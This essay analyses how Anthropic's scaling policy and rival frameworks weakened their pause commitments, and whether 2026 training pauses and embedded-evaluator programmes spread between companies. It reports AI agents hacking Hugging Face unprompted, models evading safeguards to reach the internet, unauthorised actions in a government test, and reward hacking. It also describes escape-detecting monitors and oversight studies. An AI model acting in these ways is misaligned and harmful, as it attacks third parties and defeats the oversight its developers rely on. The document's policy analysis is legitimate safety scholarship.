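The promise made almost no allowance for competitors. Anthropic said it would not use the dangers of other companies' models to excuse its own, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have qualified. Even in an emergency, Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments, and would explain its decision publicly as far as it could.

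Anthropic could also amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test.

### How the rule loosened before Anthropic needed it

After a year, Anthropic reported that it had broken some of its own rules in small ways. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk.

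The October 2024 version relaxed several of these rules. Anthropic doubled the maximum interval between tests to six months because the old deadline had led staff to test often instead of thoroughly. It dropped the fixed margin because the science of testing couldn't support such a precise figure. These reasons are believable, but the changes also made it easier for the company to comply.

Anthropic also changed what would trigger stricter safeguards. Under the first version, a model needed ASL-3 protections if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself. Anthropic now thought such abilities didn't justify ASL-3, so a model that reached a similar level would only lead to more tests and faster preparation. The new version was stricter in other ways. It added a threshold for automating AI research and required Anthropic to show that a model was safely below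 each threshold instead of relying on tests chosen in advance.

The most important change for competition was in a footnote, under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate.

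This was close to the opposite of the principle Anthropic had stated in 2023. Anthropic still measured a model's dangerous abilities against what people could do with the online resources of 2023, so better models from rivals would not raise the thresholds. But once a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic could now reduce the required safeguards in response to a rival's behaviour. It could do so even if the rival was not a rogue state and the catastrophe was not imminent.

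Few readers would have learned of this from Anthropic's summaries. Anthropic's list of the most notable changes omits the footnote, and its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the update as keeping the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its general promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below, though it added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes. In May, the company narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised.

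Anthropic argued that the main biological danger at this level came from many people using a model without its safeguards, which was more likely to happen if somebody found a general way around the filters than if an employee stole the weights. Few employees could steal them anyway. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change in the same month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anyone relying on the policy would have seen the standard become easier to meet just as it began to apply.

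### What version 3 gave up

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to another threshold: the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to set out the most pressing risks of the model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

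Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic kept only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The written case on the model's aims became a recommendation from Anthropic to the whole industry.

In Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic lists what it will do itself and, separately, what it thinks every leading developer should do. It says of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Most of the expensive safeguards are on that list, including protecting the most capable models from theft by states. Anthropic gave the collective action problem as its reason, since a careful company that stops alone lets careless ones set the pace of development.

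Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and it promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons. It must now also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining why it decided to go ahead. Another new duty is to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it grades itself on, though it says the goals "are not hard commitments".

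The table shows how the promise to stop changed.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | How rivals could affect this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its models' abilities outran its safety measures | It could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | If it could provide neither the required safeguards nor equally good stopgaps | It could lower the safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent ones |
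| 2.2, May 2025 | As before, with fewer insiders covered by the security standard | As before |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It made no general promise to stop | It would adopt the stronger safeguards if it had a clear lead or if its rivals adopted them |

Anthropic therefore kept the safeguards it had already paid for and withdrew its unconditional promise of the ones it had yet to build.

### A broken promise or an honest admission

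People who had believed that Anthropic would pause saw version 3 as a broken promise. Defenders of version 3 replied that the promise had always depended on what rivals did, and that Anthropic was now being open about this. The earlier texts support parts of both views.

The 2023 text fits the first view well. Anthropic committed to pausing, planned how to pay for a pause, and refused to treat rivals' models as an excuse. In March 2025, it still called its RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund write that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

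The defence has some support from October 2024 onwards, when Anthropic added the footnote about competitors. For nearly thirteen months before then, the only exception was for an extreme emergency. An exception that narrow did not make the promise "always conditional" in the sense the defence depends on.

Version 3 goes further than the footnote, which applied only if a rival had crossed a threshold without proper safeguards or was about to. Anthropic withdrew the promise in advance, acknowledging in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Version 3 also changes the default from strict safeguards that Anthropic could loosen to basic ones that it could exceed.

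The policy had always allowed amendments, and Anthropic followed the procedure for making them. It also announced the change publicly before it was due to pause. But that is little comfort to anyone who joined the company, or argued against stricter regulation, because they believed it would pause. Judging by the policy texts, Anthropic made a nearly unconditional promise, made it conditional in a footnote, and then withdrew it before the condition had been met.

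Williams and Freund were unhappy at first that Anthropic withdrew the promise, but came to see the change more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused when the time came, and fallen behind; kept it but used the footnote, which would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot; or dropped it openly and offered other measures. They prefer the third option. They were less worried than other critics partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

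The temptation they describe remains, however. Under version 3, Anthropic can still justify a dangerous model partly by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose. If it does, it must state how large the risk is in absolute terms, compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of going ahead and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These conditions make the argument easier to examine, but the company making it still wants to release the model.

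Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much. For instance, it could have set minimum staffing for its safety goals or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability.

The dispute matters for whether restraint spreads because a rival deciding whether to match a pause needs to believe the pause will last. Anthropic has now shown that it will revise a promise when keeping it seems to require giving up too much. A rival would be sensible to give less weight to Anthropic's next promise and more to what it can see Anthropic doing.

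### When Anthropic would hold back because of its rivals

An appendix to version 3.4 (July 2026) describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour would change what Anthropic does. Anthropic calls these commitments "necessarily high-level and limited".

| Situation | What must be true | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
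| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort or cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

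The commitments to delay depend on the phrase "highly capable", which Anthropic defines by a model's effect on AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five).

The definition is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, so that two years' progress takes one, and automating research is plausibly a large part of the reason. If a normal year's improvements in computing power and algorithms were together worth a ninefold increase in scale, a year at double speed would be worth about an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest progress it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

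In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. It wants to detect the point at which AI progress becomes self-reinforcing. The choice is defensible, but it means AI could do much of a company's research without triggering either promise to delay.

If the threshold were crossed, Anthropic would know what its own model could do, but to establish that it was in the lead it would need clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models. Their public products would show only what they could build some time earlier. Anthropic might learn more from evaluators who work with several companies, or from rivals that chose to disclose their progress. A rival that kept its progress secret would make the evidence less clear and so release Anthropic from the promise.

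This promise also limits how far a delay could set Anthropic back. The company would give up some or all of its lead but would not have to fall behind, and it decides itself when the lead is gone.

Keeping the commitment to match careful competitors requires even more information, because Anthropic would need to judge the safety work of every company near the threshold. Much of that work is confidential, and a rival with excellent safeguards might not want to explain them to Anthropic. Outside reviewers could help if the companies trusted them and let them share their conclusions.

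The trigger for the commitment to match a better safeguard would be the easiest to detect. The commitment has no capability threshold, so it applies to today's models, and a company can test some of a rival's protections by using the rival's product. The burden a safeguard places on the rival is harder to observe. Anthropic might see that a filter works well without knowing how much computing power the rival uses to run it or how many customers have complained.

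None of the three cases in the appendix covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic was most worried about that situation when it wrote version 3, but it does not promise to delay if it happens. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix leaves out.

Outside scrutiny might also come too late to affect such a decision. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, at least one independent reviewer must read a fuller version and comment publicly. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, and asks for their comments within 30 days. It hopes reviewers will eventually finish before the board considers the report, but does not yet require this.

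### What rivals wrote about their own competitors

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their safeguards depend on what other companies do. Both published competitor clauses in 2025, about a year before version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

In the version of its Frontier Safety Framework dated 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its own adoption of the framework "may depend on" whether others did something similar. The company argued that some safeguards do much less good unless every developer of dangerous models uses them, and it described these as "recommendations for the industry collectively". It gave no test for deciding when rivals had done too little and set no minimum for its own safeguards.

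OpenAI added a more exact clause to its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The clause allowed OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer built or released a model with dangerous abilities and lacked comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

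OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the three in force during 2025. Anthropic's footnote of October 2024 let it act when a rival was only about to cross a threshold, and did not require it to stay safer than that rival. But only Anthropic promised to push the US government for regulation if it used its clause.

Anthropic's footnote came less than four months before Google DeepMind's provision and six months before OpenAI's. OpenAI's also resembles the footnote in that both depend on a rival lacking equivalent safeguards and both require the company to be open about the change. But METR's September 2023 proposal had already included an exception for dangerous competitors and a duty to be open about using it. All three companies could have taken the idea from that proposal, along with the idea of a framework.

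Google DeepMind's clause also weakens the claim that Anthropic started the retreat, because it presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry a year before Anthropic's version 3 did. If either company borrowed the idea from the other, Anthropic did. More likely, both faced the same problem, since expensive safeguards put any company at a disadvantage when its rivals do without them.

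### Whether the retreat spread

After version 3 appeared, Williams and Freund warned that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, especially on pausing, without adding anything in return. They reasoned that many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The wording of those frameworks suggests that few had copied it closely, but a company can still use a policy's withdrawal as an excuse without having copied the policy.

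It is harder to show that a company loosened its safety promises because another company did than to show that it copied another's restraint. Accepting a delay is a sacrifice that needs explaining, but loosening a promise saves money and gives a company more freedom, so it may want to do that whatever others have done. The most useful evidence would be that a rival cited Anthropic's change, copied its new structure, or had been defending its own promise to pause until Anthropic dropped one.

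There is good evidence that several companies weakened their commitments. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's experts criticised four companies for weakening their promises to pause, and at least three of the four must have been Anthropic's rivals. But some of the changes at other companies came before version 3, so Anthropic's example cannot have caused them. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published their competitor clauses by April 2025, and xAI removed the specific capability thresholds from its framework in August 2025.

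The 2026 changes with the clearest causes have more to do with law. Microsoft began reviewing its framework less often in February, the month of version 3, citing regulatory obligations. OpenAI added a governance framework in May, when large developers already had new legal duties in California and Europe. It is not established that Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI changed anything because of what Anthropic did.

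Rivals had also not adopted the Risk Reports by 17 March 2026, when Williams and Freund updated their analysis and wrote that no other leading company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Three weeks was too soon to expect a competitor to produce one. Later reports from rivals would also be hard to interpret. Williams and Freund think the contents are broadly similar to what Californian law and the European Code of Practice already require companies to tell regulators, so a rival that published something similar might only be making public a document it had to write anyway.

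The evidence therefore fits a shared cause better than it fits imitation. Companies were competing harder, and Anthropic thought that governments had become less interested in safety. Both pressures would have pushed every company towards weaker promises, and several had begun to move that way before Anthropic rewrote its own. Version 3 may still have made later retreats less embarrassing. In December 2025, METR counted six companies with conditions for halting both development and release. A good check would be to repeat that count and ask any company that had since dropped those conditions when it first considered doing so.

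## Whether the training pauses of 2026 spread

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed their own training twice. These delays are the most direct test of whether restraint spreads, because the companies gave up time. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI, since its first pause became public two weeks after OpenAI's. But each company also had its own reason to pause, because both had just discovered that their models were breaking into other people's computers.

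### The four delays

| Date | Company | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | Next company to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | The July incident, and signs that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking | Anthropic, perhaps independently |
| Reported 2 September | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents during tests | OpenAI, after another incident |
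| Began 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until 1 October | An internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet | Anthropic, two months later |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | Until at least January | Safety and security concerns, but no particular incident | None so far |

*Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies thought reinforcement learning was part of the problem. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and it can learn to do so in ways nobody intended, such as cheating on a test or doing damage to finish a task. Pausing this stage gave the companies time to repair the process. A company might pause for that reason even if it expected no rival to join it.

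OpenAI had begun to slow down before its August announcement. On 7 August it said that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and that it was pausing some work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August it explained that preliminary evidence suggested Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its own framework. A written capability threshold had therefore contributed to a real delay, which was new. But the delay was short. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and the model was so popular that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

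OpenAI gave the dates of its second pause in a November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause covered the training and testing of its strongest models but not the rest of its business. On 29 September, nine days into the pause, OpenAI presented many new products designed to make AI more persistent and independent (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

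Anthropic's November delay is different because no accident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed that the decision was proactive. The delay also affects pre-training, the first stage of building a new model, so it postpones every later stage.

On the same day, Amodei also announced that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to help prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, the wait would take up about 15% of the time between models. If it trained one every month, the wait would take up nearly half. Even if training took no time, the company could complete at most 26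 rounds of improvement a year. The wait would therefore slow a runaway acceleration much more than it slows Anthropic now, and Amodei describes it as a small first step.

### Accident or example

The main shared cause was the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test although nobody had asked them to. Anthropic reported incidents of its own at the end of that month. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the British government's AI Security Institute.

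The order of the announcements is weaker evidence of imitation than it appears, because it doesn't show which company decided to pause first. Anthropic disclosed its pause at the start of September and said it had lasted several weeks. If the pause lasted at least three weeks and had ended by the time Anthropic disclosed it, it began by about 11 August, a week before OpenAI announced its own. Anthropic could still have been reacting to OpenAI's statement of 7 August, or only to what its own models had done.

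The two companies also responded in similar ways. Both asked METR to review their incidents, and both built systems that watch a model as it works and can stop it automatically. OpenAI's system alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the work if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. But two companies with the same problem would probably make similar fixes, and Anthropic had started some of its work earlier. It began moving about 150 product engineers to security in April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face.

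Pressure from the companies' own employees was a second shared cause. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if needed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. The letter may have made a pause easier to defend inside each company, though it asked for a government mechanism, not for companies to stop on their own.

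There is some evidence that the accident did more than warnings to make OpenAI slow down. Basu mentions a New York Times report that the company's leaders dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If the report is right, OpenAI had already heard arguments for caution but slowed down only after something went wrong.

Meta is a useful comparison because it had many of the same reasons to stop. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Meta had disclosed a testing incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment. Some of its employees had signed the letter, and it could see that two rivals had paused. Yet Nolan's article in September and Lotz's in November name only OpenAI and Anthropic as having held up training. If Meta did not pause, neither its own incident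 nor its rivals' example was enough to make it, though its incident may have been less serious.

Accidents therefore explain the pattern better than imitation does. Three of the four delays followed an incident involving the company's own models. If imitation were the stronger cause, at least one company that had no such incident should have stopped after seeing OpenAI or Anthropic do so. Only Anthropic's November delay did not follow a new incident, and Amodei had been calling for slower development since September. He had also written that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, so by his own account the July attack was still one of the reasons for slowing down.

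OpenAI's example could still have had a smaller effect. A company loses less ground by pausing while its main competitor is also paused, so OpenAI's announcement may have made it easier for Anthropic to extend its own pause or to admit to it. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to go public. Nolan describes them as competing to appear the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave. A race to the top depends on this kind of market pressure, but it rewards a short, visible pause more than a long one.

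### What the companies endorsed on 12 September

The clearest public agreement among the companies came on a single Saturday. That morning Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and having outside evaluators confirm this, not halting training.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was that a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the July attack could do catastrophic damage. He worried that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

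His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each leading company admits a team of them on a continuing basis, and they report incidents as well as checking safety practices.
- **Coordination within democracies:** companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as both sides can verify them.

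Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step would let outsiders check later promises to slow down, but it doesn't slow a company down by itself. Amodei left most of the slowing to the second and third steps, which need other companies or governments.

He also wrote that he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time well.

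According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), three rivals backed Dario Amodei's essay within nine hours. An hour after it appeared, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." His company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Ninety minutes later, Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed towards "the right path forward", although the details needed work.

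Such quick replies suggest that the essay revealed existing opinions more than it changed them. Altman had told his staff earlier that week that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Siddiqui. The day before the essay appeared, he told Fortune that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public that year. Hassabis had already called in July for an American-led body to test the most advanced models, as PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Musk's reply is the most likely to reflect a change of position, but it was only three words long and didn't commit his company to anything definite.

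Altman had also told his staff that rivals might refuse to slow down. Such distrust can keep companies racing even in an assurance game. Within days, the heads of three rival laboratories publicly said they favoured slowing down. If distrust of their intentions had been the only obstacle, a joint slowdown should have become much easier to arrange.

At the end of November, however, OpenAI and Anthropic were still deciding separately when to stop. Legal limits on coordination may explain part of this. The companies also couldn't check on one another. A public statement of support is easy to make, and some companies may have wanted to be seen to agree without wanting to slow down.

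### What Google, Meta and SpaceXAI did

On 29 September, seventeen days after the statements, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. According to Mascellino, the accord says that companies building the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems.
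2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and oversees the work.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it includes a statement that laws might eventually be sensible. Trump called it morally binding. The terms, as Mascellino describes them, include no commitment to delay a model. An outside auditor could also satisfy the third layer with far less access than an employee has.

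Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu summarises the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

The accord brought in companies that Amodei's essay had not. Meta and NVIDIA both signed it, though neither was among the companies that Berkowitz recorded as backing Amodei on 12 September. Similarly, with the Seoul commitments, a government's request had led more companies to make a promise than one company's example had. In both cases, the request got companies to adopt a commitment in writing.

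The table separates what each large developer endorsed from what it is known to have done.

| Company | Position on 12 September | Known steps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed pacing | Admitted evaluators, signed the accord and delayed its next model |
| OpenAI | Agreed, and promised to admit evaluators | Paused after an incident, signed the accord and admitted evaluators on narrower terms |
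| Google | Agreed with the general direction | Opened a research institute and signed the accord |
| SpaceXAI | Agreed | Signed the accord |
| Meta | Not among the companies that replied | Signed the accord |

Google has taken some steps too, but it is hard to count them as following anyone else's lead. On 27 August, before Amodei's essay, it announced a trial of outside testing, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The trial uses cryptographically secure environments to make test results on private models more trustworthy. It could help outsiders understand a finished model, but it wouldn't show them how Google trains its models or how fast it is developing them.

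On 16 September Google launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for its own and outside researchers to study the biggest questions about advanced AI (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). The launch came four days after Hassabis's statement, too soon for the institute to have been a response to the essay. Neither project requires Google to delay anything.

It is unclear whether Google, Meta or SpaceXAI delayed any training privately, or whether any of them gave evaluators employee-like access. A company that quietly slowed down would look the same from outside as one that carried on, so the count of two companies that stopped is a minimum.

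### How one promise passed from Anthropic to OpenAI

The commitment to embedded evaluators is the best example of imitation in these months. Altman promised to match it the day Anthropic made it, and he also proposed employee-like access. The July incident may partly explain his promise, because OpenAI had already brought in METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, to examine it. But investigating one incident is different from giving outsiders regular access, and Altman publicly credited Amodei with the idea of regular access.

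Outside experts quickly tried to define what the promise should mean. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asked every leading company to admit evaluators. It cited supportive posts by Amodei, Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. It argued that evaluators should control what they publish and be open about their methods and the access they receive. They should not belong to an AI company, have other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on their findings. It also asked companies to use several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public.

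Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why it isn't enough for outsiders to examine a model shortly before its release, as they usually have. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, and a dangerous model could do harm inside the company long before the public gets it. Only someone who can see training and internal use has a good chance of noticing either problem in time.

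Anthropic's first step, also announced on 18 September, was a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture that does not fit easily with the forum's conditions. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that Accenture helps businesses and governments use AI. This work gives Accenture practical knowledge, but also a commercial interest in the industry it is judging. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how to pay for independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see.

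The more independent arrangement is with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October, less than five weeks after the promise, that METR had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its assessments. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is another evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings before publication.

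On 5 November, METR published its first report from inside Anthropic, on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in cuts "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely and describe what was missing. Readers, including rival companies, can therefore see what METR concluded but must take much of its reasoning on trust.

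OpenAI announced its version on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with its own task:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the systems that monitor models.
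- **Transluce** has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

Critics say these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read staff's internal messages about their work. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantial conversation, which might well deter employees from making complaints.

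OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Assessors also have a process for getting a statement from the company about things they have learned informally.

Some of the terms are better than this criticism suggests. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way, but it can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits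 as an essential part of the agreement. METR's report shows that Anthropic also controls much of what the public sees.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI described the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the stronger promise of 12 September. If that was deliberate, the accord had the unwelcome effect of giving OpenAI a less demanding promise to keep, much as the European Code had given Microsoft a minimum to which it reduced its reviews.

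Goodfire's independence is also in question. Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

OpenAI therefore adopted Anthropic's promise within a few hours and a weaker form of the practice in about two months. It gave up some privacy and staff time, so it did more than adopt the practice in writing. But the evaluators at OpenAI can't yet verify pacing, which is what Amodei most wanted them to do. METR is now working with both companies. At Anthropic it has studied how fast research is moving, while its assignments at OpenAI concern misbehaviour and monitoring. None of the four assignments was designed to confirm a slowdown if OpenAI told Anthropic it had made one.

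Evaluators also need some influence over what a company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators' work "may not amount to much" if their findings have little effect on development decisions. As far as the public record shows, neither company has yet delayed a model because an embedded evaluator objected.

### Whether the delays were self-serving or too short

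Sacks made the sharpest accusation on the night of 12 September. Berkowitz reports that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their statements would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often by making it harder for others to compete.

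The companies had political reasons to speak up. The midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators wanted to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid restrictions designed by others. This pressure was another shared cause that would have encouraged all four companies to say similar things on the same day, even if none cared what the others thought.

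Anthropic's later conduct is evidence against part of the charge. As Sacks had demanded, it delayed its next model without a law requiring it to, and it did so nearly four weeks after the election. OpenAI's second pause is weaker evidence because a security failure prompted it. In the November essay, Amodei also proposed principles for legislation covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement and the pace of AI generally. According to Lotz, he wants any federal law to set mainly a minimum standard, leaving states free to be stricter in most areas. A company that wanted a weak national law to override stricter state laws would ask for the opposite.

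But a strict minimum could also protect large companies. Anthropic expects to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation with Accenture, and few new competitors could afford anything similar. A six-week delay might be worth accepting in exchange for rules that kept them out for years. This protection depends largely on whether the law would apply only to the largest developers, as California's mostly does. Anthropic's voluntary delays are compatible with both sincere concern and commercial calculation.

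The other criticism is that the delays are too short to matter. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total and stopped only part of its work. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a large difference, and 25 days is about 7% of one year. A pause can also be less of a sacrifice than its length suggests. OpenAI was short of computing power for its customers in September, so it could have profitably used any chips that a training pause freed. It is not established whether OpenAI moved chips in this way.

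AI was also speeding up Anthropic's model development. MPR News reports that METR's findings about the size of the speedup worried people in the field. If AI tools let Anthropic do two months' work in one, it could make up a six-week delay in six weeks.

The companies reply that they never proposed to stop. Amodei considers a full pause impossible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He describes the November measures as first steps that he hopes to formalise. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. A short delay can be worthwhile if it gives staff time to repair a specific fault, as the pauses in August and September were meant to do, but it is much less useful for letting safety research catch up.

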